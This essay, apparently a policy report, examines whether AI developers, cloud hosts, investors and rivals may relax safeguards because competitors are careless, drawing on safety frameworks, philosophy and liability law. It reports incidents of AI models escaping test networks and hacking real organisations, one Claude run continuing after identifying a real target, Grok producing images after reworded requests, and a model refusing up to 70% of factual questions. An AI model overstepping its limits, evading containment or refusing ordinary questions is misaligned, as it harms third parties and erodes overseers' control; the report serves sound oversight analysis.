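OpenAI says the third condition is there to avoid a race to the bottom, but it only partly does so. Suppose every lab's safeguards score 10 out of 10 until Alder's fall to 2. A lab with OpenAI's clause could then lower its own to 3, and so could every other lab that had copied the clause. None of them would fall below Alder, but the least careful company would have determined how far the others could lower their safeguards.

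The same framework also has OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, without requiring any of these conditions to be met. OpenAI does promise elsewhere in the document to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The clause about competitors was an exception to that commitment. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer contains the commitment, so the exception is unnecessary. It lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies' actions and, separately, what Anthropic thinks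 the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

In an appendix, Anthropic makes some promises that depend on what competitors do. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic alone has such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, even if it has to delay. If any competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will also try to match it.

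In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay if it has no lead and a competitor is careless, the situation Dogwood says it is in. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

The new policy does make this reasoning harder to hide. If Anthropic judges that the industry's models pose a high risk but goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the chief executive cannot approve the decision without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold it to its public mission.

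Anthropic's policy describes a world in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, and says this "has not yet arisen". Anthropic also promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, so its rewrite of the policy weakened its promises about future models without removing a safeguard from a current one. But the old clause applied only if a competitor had crossed a threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic changed the policy because of what competitors might do later.

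Anthropic had another reason for the change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that its models had reached a threshold, because doing so would require expensive safeguards or even a pause. That was a real defect, but it would have existed even if every other lab had been careful.

OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, and it doesn't appear to have done so. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still applying the framework in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced stronger safeguards for Astra, the first model it had rated as critical for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*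 (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. With an overhead that large, a company might want the option of lowering its safeguards if its competitors had no such overhead.

### The case for dropping a redundant safeguard

Suppose $25 million of Dogwood's $40 million went on staff and computing, and the other $15 million was business it lost because its filter also refused harmless questions from biologists. If an attacker whom Dogwood turns away just opens Alder's app, keeping the safeguard makes the public no safer, though it lets Dogwood's managers feel that they are not to blame. The $40 million could instead have paid for vaccine research or for watching hospitals for early signs of an outbreak.

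The safeguard could even do harm. If careful companies take on burdens that careless ones avoid, customers will move to the careless ones. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, while responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Google DeepMind similarly says in its framework that some protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

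Other industries also consider marginal risk, but they seldom use a rival's weaker safeguards to justify lowering their own. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add little danger, though Williams and colleagues point out that those laboratories have strict regulators. A European transport rule requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so its baseline is good practice. It is hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline spend less on safety because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

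Even at its strongest, the argument is that the $40 million is being wasted. That supports spending the money on protection that works, but gives no particular reason for Dogwood to keep it as profit. Dogwood might answer that a company doesn't owe the public what it saves by cutting a useless expense, which is fair if the safeguard really was useless.

### Whether Dogwood can know that

Williams and colleagues divide the claim into three steps. A company has to establish that the competitor's model is dangerous enough to matter, that the model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the company's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase total risk. The frameworks don't specify how companies carry out any of these steps.

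Companies have trouble measuring the dangers of their own models, let alone anyone else's. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it was unsure whether the model needed them. If Dogwood is unsure about Alder's model and wrongly decides that it's dangerous, Dogwood instead removes protections from its own model.

Safeguards are even harder to see from outside. If Dogwood's testers get a dangerous answer out of Alder's model, they might conclude that Alder has no safeguard, when Alder has staff who review such conversations and ban the user. Labs sometimes agree to test each other's models, which helps. Open-weight models are the easiest to check, because Dogwood can download them and Alder can't add a hidden monitor to other people's copies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let developers use open models as a baseline for protection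 against theft. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers may do so for other safeguards.

For misuse, the third step depends on three conditions:

- **Awareness.** Attackers know that the competitor's model will help them.
- **Easy switching.** They can move to it with little trouble.
- **No complementarity.** Having both models is no more useful to them than having one.

Attackers may well choose the model they know over the one that would help them most. Suppose a man who already subscribes to Dogwood's model wants to grow a pathogen and has never heard of Alder. If Dogwood's safeguard blocks him, he may give up. OpenAI's promise to announce any reduction in its safeguards makes the company more accountable, but the announcement would also alert attackers to the weakened safeguards.

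Attackers can usually switch to another model easily, but switching from an app to an open-weight model is harder because the model may need powerful computers and some skill to run. Open-weight models, which Dogwood can check most easily, may therefore be the hardest for attackers to switch to.

Williams and colleagues think the complementarity condition is the least likely to hold. Alder's model might be better at explaining how to alter a pathogen, and Dogwood's at working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Someone with access to both could get further than with either alone.

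These conditions concern only people who set out to do harm. The risk of accidents depends instead on how many people use a model. If Dogwood's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, it puts Dogwood's users at risk whether or not Alder's does the same. The argument is weaker still if a model might escape human control, since each unsafe model is a separate chance of that happening and several escaped models might help one another.

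### How much danger Dogwood adds

Suppose Dogwood's model, without its safeguard, creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, just as Alder's does. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.999 × 0.999, or 99.8001%, so the chance of disaster rises from 0.1% to 0.1999%. If every attacker would have used Alder's model anyway, the chance stays at 0.1%.

| Assumption | Chance of disaster | Expected harm added by Dogwood |
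|---|---|---|
| Every attacker would have used Alder's model anyway | 0.1% | None |
| Half of them would have | About 0.15% | About $50 million |
| The two risks are independent | 0.1999% | $99.9 million |
| Independent risks, plus a 0.05% chance of an attack that needs both models | About 0.25% | About $150 million |

Dogwood's $40 million saving exceeds the added harm only if at least about 60% of the attackers who would succeed with its model would also have succeeded with Alder's. Even this test favors Dogwood, because it offsets risk to the public with savings that Dogwood keeps.

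Dogwood also has to allow for being wrong. If it is 80% sure of each of the three steps and its errors are independent, it can be only about 51% sure of all three. If being wrong means the two risks are independent, the expected harm from dropping the safeguard is 49% of $99.9 million, or about $49 million. So even a company that thinks it is probably right should keep the safeguard.

The clauses are also vague about how much extra risk is too much. If ten labs each decide that an extra 0.01 percentage points isn't "meaningful", together they double the risk that Alder created. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog in slowly heating water. Each lab would use a baseline that earlier labs had already raised. A fixed baseline would prevent this, and Anthropic's policy has one for a different purpose. To assess whether a model could help make new biological weapons, the policy suggests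 comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

### "It makes no difference whether I do it"

Suppose Dogwood turns out to be right that every attacker would have used Alder's model. Has it then done nothing wrong?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this sort of excuse in 1975. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a plate of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch and clearly leaves that person hungry. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers are just as hungry, but now every bandit can say that nobody notices the loss of one bean. Glover replied that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is as bad as leaving one villager hungry.

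Derek Parfit described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current running through each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the increase from a single press, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

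Both cases are replies to a lab that says its own 0.01 points are too few to matter. Dogwood instead says that the whole danger already existed. Parfit had a closer case, in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit held that both acted wrongly because together they killed him. To avoid blaming people who had nothing to do with the harm, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently.

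Before Dogwood removed its safeguard, that group was Alder alone, which could have ended the danger by fixing its model. Now a fix by Alder wouldn't be enough, because attackers could move to Dogwood. Dogwood has therefore joined the group, even though the chance of disaster hasn't changed.

This matters as soon as Alder improves. Suppose Alder adds the missing safeguard after six months and the risk is spread evenly over the year. If Dogwood had kept its own safeguard, the chance of disaster that year would have been 0.05%. Without Dogwood's safeguard, attackers switch to its model and the chance stays at 0.1%. Dogwood has added $50 million in expected harm, even though every one of those attackers would have preferred Alder's model. A company bound by OpenAI's third condition would have to strengthen its safeguards at that point, because it must stay more protective than the other developer.

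Alder could also use Dogwood's excuse, arguing that a safeguard isn't worth the money when attackers can go to Dogwood. Each company could then point to the other indefinitely, and both would be right that acting alone would achieve nothing. OpenAI's third condition prevents this too, since two companies can't each be more protective than the other. The companies could also solve the problem by agreeing to restore the safeguards together.

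Some philosophers doubt that an act can be wrong if avoiding it would change nothing. In 2011, Shelly Kagan accepted that an act's effects are what count but thought people were too quick to assume there were none. One shopper who buys a chicken usually has no effect on how many chickens farmers raise. But if the shop orders a new crate of 25 after every 25 sales, one purchase in 25 triggers an order, so each purchase adds one chicken on average. On this view, Dogwood would not be at fault if it could be certain that every attacker would switch. Because it can't be certain, it has to count the attackers who might not switch.

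Anthropic argues for staying in the race on the grounds that a careful lab makes things better by continuing. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case, in which George, an unemployed chemist who opposes biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. George knows that if he refuses, a keener chemist will take it. Williams thought it far too quick to conclude that George must accept, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Someone who disagrees with Williams might still worry that any lab can claim to be in George's position. The argument is convincing only if the lab really is safer than whoever would replace it, and each safeguard it drops reduces that advantage.

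### When either of two causes would have been enough

Defendants make the same excuse in court. Courts normally ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. Under that test, if two careless people start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, each could blame the other and the owner would get nothing. American courts generally treat both fires as causes. Minnesota's supreme court did so in 1920, in a case about a railway whose fire had merged with another.

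Williams and colleagues give the example of a man who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a type of cancer. No mine could have saved him by taking precautions on its own, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

In Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services, the best-known English asbestos case, workers had inhaled asbestos while working for more than one careless employer, and doctors couldn't tell whose asbestos had caused their mesothelioma. No worker could show that any particular employer was probably responsible, so under the usual test all the employers would have escaped liability. In 2002 the House of Lords held each of them liable because each had materially increased the risk. Four years later it ruled that an employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created, but Parliament quickly reversed this for mesothelioma,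 so that a victim could recover full compensation from any one liable employer.

Both fires are known to have reached the house, but in Fairchild nobody knew which employer had done the damage. Dogwood's liability would likewise depend on what the attacker did and what the victims could prove.

| What the attacker did | Dogwood's likely position |
|---|---|
| Used only Alder's model | Not a cause of the epidemic, however careless Dogwood was |
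| Used only Dogwood's model | A cause, even though Alder's model was available |
| Used both, when either would have been enough | A cause, as with the merged fires |
| Used one of them, but nobody can tell which | Liable only if a court extends an exception like Fairchild's |

Dogwood's excuse is weakest if the attacker used only its model. When one man poisons a traveller's water and another shoots the traveller before he can drink it, the shooter can't defend himself by arguing that the poison would have killed the traveller anyway. Victims are most likely to lose in court if nobody can tell which model the attacker used. English judges have kept the Fairchild exception narrow, and the American alternative of dividing damages by market share has its own difficulties.

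The victims would also have to prove that Dogwood was careless. Dogwood would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger, because it had once installed a safeguard against it. If Dogwood had made an announcement like the one OpenAI's clause requires, the victims' lawyers could cite it as an admission that the company removed the safeguard deliberately.

Dogwood's best defence might be that most labs had followed Alder by then, so it was only doing what was normal in the industry. Courts take that defence seriously but don't have to accept it. In 1932 a US appeals court found two tugs unfit for sea because they had no working radios to warn them of a storm, although most tug owners didn't supply radios. The judge, Learned Hand, wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

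## What investors, hosts and suppliers are required to do

The United Nations and several governments have written standards for companies whose suppliers, customers or investments harm people. Cedar can already use these standards to decide how to deal with a careless partner. Most aren't enforceable in court, but they cover what a company should do to prevent harm more fully than the law of damages does.

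### Causing, contributing and being linked

*Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011) is the best known of these standards, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed it in June 2011. Under the principles, a company's duties depend on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it, or is directly linked to it through a business relationship.

| Position | Example | What the company should do | Remedy for victims |
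|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | Alder releases its model without the safeguard | Stop or prevent the harm | Yes |
| Contributes to it | Cedar prepares servers for the launch, knowing that Alder skipped tests | Stop contributing, and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains | Yes, alone or with others |
| Is directly linked to it | A firm resells Alder's model and has no way of knowing about the tests | Use its leverage, try to get more if it has too little, and consider leaving if that fails | Not required, though it may choose to help |

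The principles cover harm that might happen as well as harm that already has. An epidemic would threaten people's rights to life and health, so Cedar has a duty to help prevent one, but it would owe a remedy only if people fell ill.

The UN human rights office confirmed in 2013 that even a minority shareholding counts as a business relationship, so Amazon isn't exempt from these duties just because its Anthropic shares carry no votes. But Birch has no business relationship with Alder, and its $60 million doesn't create one. Ruggie noted that the public may call a company complicit for benefiting from an abuse, but he didn't use that benefit to decide what the company should do.

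A company can move from being linked to a harm to contributing to it. In 2017 a group of banks argued that a bank would not usually contribute to harm through its loans to clients. Ruggie disagreed. He thought it depended on how far the bank had enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it could or should have known about it, and how good its efforts to reduce it were. That year the UN human rights office advised the campaign group BankTrack that a bank could eventually count as contributing if it knows about a continuing harm and takes no reasonable steps against it.

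The banks had reason to worry, because nobody has said how long "eventually" is, and a company with little influence might be blamed for failing to change a much bigger partner. But the office asked only for reasonable steps, and a small reseller that complained, got nowhere and stopped selling the model would have met that standard. Cedar can't rely on the banks' argument, because it was contributing from the first day.

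### The OECD Guidelines and European law

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, uses the same three positions in its guidelines for multinational companies. It revised the guidelines in 2023 to cover the development and use of technology, and to make clearer that a company should look at how its customers use its products as well as how its suppliers behave. A contribution has to be substantial, so the electricity company that powers Cedar's data centre probably wouldn't count as contributing. Each government that has signed up must run an office that hears complaints. These offices can mediate and publish their findings, but they can't order a company to pay anyone.

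The UN human rights office has run B-Tech, a project on technology companies, since 2019. It applies Ruggie's principles to what customers do with a product after the sale and to investors in the company that made it.

The European Union went further in 2024 with a directive that turns parts of these standards into law, but cut it back before any company had to comply. Under changes negotiators agreed in December 2025, the directive will apply from July 2029 to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies that earn that much in the EU. National regulators will be able to fine them. The changes removed both a common EU rule on liability to victims and the duty to end a business relationship as a last resort, though a company may still have to suspend one.

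The directive might not cover even a very large cloud host's dealings with a developer. It covers a company's suppliers but very few of its customers, and a developer that rents computers is a customer. If the host also resells the developer's model, the developer is a supplier too, and the host would probably have to check how the model was made. Cedar's duties could therefore depend on whether its lawyers treat the developer as a customer or a supplier, which is a poor basis for deciding whether anyone checks for a missing safeguard.

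### Using leverage

Ruggie defined leverage as the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. A host or investor usually has the most leverage over a developer before signing a contract, because afterwards the developer has the servers or the money.

Cedar's first chance to set safety requirements is therefore in its contract with Alder. The contract could require Alder to run particular tests, report serious incidents within three days, and accept a pause in service if a safeguard is missing. Without that last term, pausing service might breach the contract, and Alder could sue.

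Cedar then needs to see the test results, or pay someone independent to repeat the tests, before it puts the model on sale. It can also open access gradually. Microsoft added Grok, then owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, to its cloud service in May 2025, days after Grok started bringing up "white genocide" (*Microsoft strikes deal with Musk to host Grok AI*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Microsoft was more careful with the next version, Grok 4, which it offered to only a handful of customers at first, in a private preview, according to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*.

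An investor can attach conditions to its next payment. This works even for a shareholder without voting rights, as long as the developer still needs money. Selling existing shares has much less effect, because another investor buys them and the developer loses no money.

If Alder breaks its promises, Cedar can suspend the service. It should suspend only as much as it needs to remove the danger, perhaps just the model's answers about biology, so that hospitals and schools using the model for other things don't suddenly lose it. Cedar should end the contract only as a last resort. Under Ruggie's principles, a company should move through these steps faster when the harm is more severe, so Cedar should move very quickly if the danger is an epidemic.

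A small host may find that Alder ignores all of this. Ruggie suggests getting more leverage, for example by acting with other companies. But competing hosts that agree to boycott a developer could break competition law, so they would do better to ask a regulator or standards body to set common terms.

### Whether leaving makes things worse

The usual objection to leaving is that a less careful company will take over. If Cedar drops Alder, the new host may never ask about tests, and Cedar will lose any chance to change Alder's mind. Ruggie took this objection seriously and said a company should consider what harm its departure might do.

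How much the objection matters depends on the odds. Suppose $50 million of the expected harm is still to come, and there is a 60% chance that another host would take the model the next day. By leaving, Cedar would prevent 40% of that expected harm, or $20 million. If staying would give it a 50% chance of getting Alder to install the safeguard at once, that would prevent $25 million, so Cedar should stay.

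Now suppose the new host would also switch off the monitoring that Cedar does, adding $10 million to the expected harm. Leaving then prevents only $14 million of harm, so staying is better if Cedar has more than a 28% chance of success. But if Alder has ignored two deadlines and the chance has fallen to 10%, staying prevents $5 million, and Cedar should leave.

So the objection can justify staying for a while, but only for a company that is using its influence and has a decent chance of succeeding. A host that collects its 20% and never raises the subject has no influence to lose. A host that would never leave has less leverage while it stays, because Alder knows it won't act on a threat to leave.

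Cedar is also a bad judge of its own chances, since it earns money every month it keeps trying. It could deal with this by setting a deadline and telling Alder, and preferably a regulator, what will happen on that date.

### Grok in the app stores

In the weeks around New Year 2026, users of the social network X, which Musk also owns, found that they could use Grok to undress people in photographs. They made sexualised images of women and children, many from pictures of real people who hadn't agreed. Storyboard18's *Apple and Google App stores still host dozens of AI nudify apps* cites an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 22,000 of which involved children. Copyleaks, a firm that analyses online content, counted images posted directly to X without the subject's consent and estimated roughly one a minute, which would be about 16,000 in 11 days. The two estimates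 may not measure the same thing.

Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores immediately and keep them out until Musk dealt with the problem (Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). On 14 January, a coalition including the feminist group UltraViolet and the National Organization for Women made the same demand in open letters (Reuters, *Women's, advocacy groups call on Apple, Google to drop X and Grok*, 2026). UltraViolet's *Open Letter Signed by Coalition of 28 Organizations* argues that Grok's sexualized images were criminal and also broke the stores' rules. A day later, X announced that Grok would stop producing images of real people in a state of undress where such images are illegal (SiliconANGLE, *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people*, 2026).

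Apple said nothing in public, but it was already putting pressure on Musk's companies. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) describes a letter from Apple to the senators, which NBC News later obtained. Apple had found X and Grok in breach of its rules and told the developers to produce a plan for moderating content. It rejected their first fix as insufficient. In the next round, according to Apple's account quoted in Leeman's *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk’s Grok From App Store*, X had "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok had not. Apple rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app, then approved it after more changes.

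Apple had used nearly every kind of leverage short of removal, and it got results. X and xAI were suing Apple at the time, partly for allegedly delaying its review of Grok, which Apple denies. But when NBC News retested Grok in April, it could still get similar images by rewording its requests. Under Ruggie's principles, Apple should keep using its leverage for as long as the harm continues, and the harm continued after Apple approved a version of the app.

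Apple could also have moved faster. Grok stayed in the App Store while Apple and xAI argued over fixes, and people were making new images every day. Apple could have given xAI 48 hours to switch off photo editing until a fix worked, and Grok's other users would have lost very little.

Google also kept Grok in its store, and it is unclear whether Google made similar demands in private. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), an article by a campaigner, reports that both stores still carried the app in December 2026. It also reports that Virginia and Oregon had just sued SpaceX, which now owns Grok, over the images.

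The stores' earnings from Grok seem to have been small by their standards. MacRumors' *Apple Made Nearly $900 Million From Generative AI Apps Last Year* (2026) gives estimates that Apple collected nearly $900 million in fees from generative AI apps in 2025, about 5% of it, or $45 million, from Grok. Appfigures' *X's Revenue Doubled When It Split Grok Into Its Own App* estimates that users spent $17 million in the Grok app and $29 million in the X app in December 2025. If the stores kept 30%, the most Apple charges, they made about $14 million from the two apps that month. Most of that money probably had nothing to do with making undressed images of people, and the stores would have earned that portion from a safe Grok too.

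The senators and the coalition made demands of the app stores, but not of the companies that supplied xAI with computing power or money. xAI announced on 6 January that it had raised $20 billion, Hinchliffe (2026) reported in *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk’s xAI* while the scandal was still growing. Those investors could have asked for a working safeguard before they paid. *All’s quiet on the xAI investor front* reports that The Atlantic got no answer about the images from the top xAI investors it approached, or from Nvidia, Google, Apple, Oracle or AMD, which supply xAI with infrastructure.

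Microsoft's position is less clear. It sold access to Grok models, but that doesn't show anyone made the images on its machines. If nobody did, Microsoft wasn't directly linked to this harm through its hosting. It still had good reason to check what its own customers could do with the models.

Grok was not the only app of this kind. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reports that researchers using accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy found 135 apps that could undress people in photos or put them into pornographic videos. The apps had earned $3.9 billion. (Sherman gives this as Apple's and Google's own revenue, but the stores' fees are only part of it.) Apple tightened its rules three days after the researchers asked for comment. Some developers pass Apple's review with a harmless app and add the undressing tool later, so a host that tests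 a product only once, before launch, can easily miss the danger. Removing an app from the store also doesn't always stop it from working, because apps that the stores had taken down still ran on the researchers' phones.

The three senators wrote to both companies again in November. According to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026), they questioned whether the stores could spot repeat offenders and monitor apps after approving them.

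### One testing contractor, four developers

A contractor that tests models for several labs may know more about the danger than any of its clients, but it depends on them for its income. Irregular, an Israeli start-up, builds simulated company networks and has AI models try to hack into them. In 2026 some of those networks were accidentally left connected to the real internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations.

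Anthropic gave the fullest account. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after the Hugging Face break-in and found six in which Claude had attacked real systems, compromising three organisations. In four runs, the invented target had the same name as a real company. Claude broke into the real company's database and continued after finding evidence that the system was real. In another run, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it.

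Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, once by guessing a password and twice with login details found in public code. Google says the model stopped each time it detected that the company was real. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, relaying The Guardian's reporting, adds that Google made sure the three companies knew but saw no need to tell the public, because Gemini had done no damage.

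Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told all four labs about the incidents in late July, and that the labs then disclosed them separately over seven weeks. On 7 August, at least a week after telling Google, Irregular called the three incidents then public "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but wouldn't say whether other clients had been affected, according to Martin (2026) in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. A week later, Irregular published an explanation without giving the total number of real attacks. Google's involvement became public last, in September.

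On Ruggie's scale, Irregular contributed to the break-ins because it ran the networks. The labs probably contributed too. Anthropic said the machines were left online because of a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but a lab that has a model act as a hacker should check for itself that the model can't get out of the test network. Irregular and the labs therefore each had to stop the tests, make sure the affected companies knew about the break-ins, and help repair any damage.

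Whether Irregular should have disclosed the fault publicly is harder to settle. It may have owed its clients confidentiality, and a contractor that embarrasses one lab could lose other labs as clients. But other firms run similar tests and could have checked their own networks sooner if they had known how widespread the fault was.

Sharing a contractor also has an advantage, because Irregular could warn four labs about a fault that each might otherwise have had to discover alone. The labs could benefit more from this by changing their contracts. The contracts should require Irregular to warn every client within days of finding a fault in its test networks, and allow it to report the fault to a public authority. They should also let it publish the number of incidents after a fixed period, whether or not every client is ready.

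### What Cedar should do

Cedar should have refused to prepare any servers until Alder ran the missing tests. Since it didn't, it should now do the following, in this order:

1. **Limit the danger the same day.** Cedar should block the model's answers on growing pathogens, or restrict them to biologists whose identity it has checked. If it can't do either, it should suspend the model, because nobody can call back a pathogen.
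2. **Ask for the evidence.** It should tell Alder in writing which tests are missing, and ask for whatever results Alder has.
3. **Set a deadline and offer help.** A month is reasonable if the first step has removed most of the danger. With no protection at all, each month of the year adds about $8 million in expected harm. Cedar should put its share of the revenue towards the $30 million safeguard and claim the cost back from Alder.
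4. **Suspend the whole model if Alder misses the deadline.** Cedar should also tell a public authority what is missing, so that Alder can't simply move the model to a host that doesn't know.
5. **End the contract if Alder still refuses.** By then Cedar has little chance of changing Alder's mind, so it can no longer defend staying.
6. **Help to compensate anyone who is hurt.** Cedar contributed to the release, so it would owe the victims a remedy even if it had done everything else on this list, and the $100 million it earned would not be the limit.

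## What rivals are required to do

Birch can't do most of what is on that list. It has no contract with Alder, so it can't demand test results, set a deadline or suspend the model. But it has skilled testers, its own models and some influence with regulators.

Birch might have to act because it is able to help (rescue), because it gained (benefit), or because it contributed to the danger (complicity). Together, these arguments support several steps that require little sacrifice, but they give much less support to steps that would require Birch to give up sales or delay its own models.

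### Checking its own models

When Alder's safeguard fails, Birch should look for the same fault in its own models. Birch doesn't need any of those three reasons to do so, because every developer already has to keep its own models safe, and Birch now knows of a specific fault to check for.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic started searching its own past tests on 23 July, according to its paper *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three break-ins by 24 July. On 27 July it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the contractor whose test networks Claude had been using. It published its findings on 30 July and urged other labs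 to run similar checks.

Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic said its AI models hacked into other companies’ systems during testing*, that the earliest break-in dated from April, but Anthropic hadn't noticed any of them until OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. The first two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment, while the search found that Claude had used an internet connection left open by mistake. A lab should therefore check for the exact weakness a competitor has reported and for related ones. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) links Irregular to the Hugging Face breach as well, but ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular had no part in it.

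Such a check costs little compared with the harm it could prevent. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 5% chance that its own model has Alder's flaw, which would again create $100 million in expected harm. A check certain to find the flaw in time would be worth up to $5 million.

### Not exploiting the danger

Birch may accept customers who leave Alder, and it may truthfully advertise that its own model has the missing safeguard. Buyers can rarely judge a model's safety for themselves, so accurate comparisons help them. But Birch shouldn't embarrass Alder by publishing the exact prompts that get Alder's model to help with a pathogen, or keep quiet about a flaw in that model until there is a scandal.

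Complicity explains most of this duty, because publishing the prompts would help attackers. The argument from benefit extends the duty slightly. If Birch doubled its prices for hospitals that urgently needed to stop using Alder's model, it would not add to the danger, but Pasternak's objection to profiting from a wrong at the victims' expense would still apply. By not raising its prices, Birch would give up only money it had no good claim to.

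A company's comparison of itself with a rival is harder to judge when the company has just had an accident of its own. In its July post, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed ways its own incidents differed. It described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends. Yet one of its models had kept attacking a target after identifying it as real. Anthropic reported this too, and said it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent testing organisation, which would see all the transcripts. Those steps make its comparison easier to trust, but Anthropic was still comparing itself favourably with a competitor.

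### Warning the developer

If Birch finds a flaw that nobody else knows about, it should tell Alder. The duty of rescue is enough to support this, because reporting the flaw is such a small burden compared with the danger. Birch's $60 million gain makes it hard for Birch to claim it can't afford to report, but the gain doesn't create the duty.

Software companies already warn competitors in this way. Google's Project Zero team looks for security flaws in other companies' products as well as its own. It normally gives the developer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In January 2015 it published details of a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that Google seemed more interested in catching it out than in protecting customers. Google soon began allowing up to 14 extra days when a fix was on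 its way.

A standard deadline makes it harder for a company to time its warnings to suit its sales. But 90 days is far too long for a flaw that could start an epidemic, and publishing the details afterwards would help attackers. Birch should give Alder a few days at most, then report the flaw to a public authority. If Birch has to warn the public, it should say that the flaw exists without explaining how to exploit it.

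### Testing each other's models

Birch can test some of Alder's model from outside, but Alder's filters may interfere. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, by agreement, each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and each relaxed some of their filters so the other's tests could run. They exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used a version of Claude to hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and had Claude score the results, usually with the tested model's identity hidden. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often went along with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event. Claude Opus 4 sometimes did too, but resisted more. Overall, OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's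 own models or better.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude was good at keeping to its original instructions when a user tried to override them. In tests, it was worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. It declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, which prevented some mistakes but made it less useful.

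It's unclear how much the exercise improved safety. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, and it had launched a newer model, GPT-5, before the results came out. The tests also couldn't have stopped an unsafe release, because the models were already on sale. Both labs warned against precise comparisons, since each knew its own models better than the other's.

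The duty to rescue supports asking Birch to join such tests as its fair share of the work, but Alder could refuse. Rules requiring outside testing before release would cover labs that don't volunteer.

### Telling the authorities or the public

If Alder ignores the warning, Birch should report the flaw to an authority that can act. The incident-reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union don't require this, because they cover incidents involving a developer's own models.

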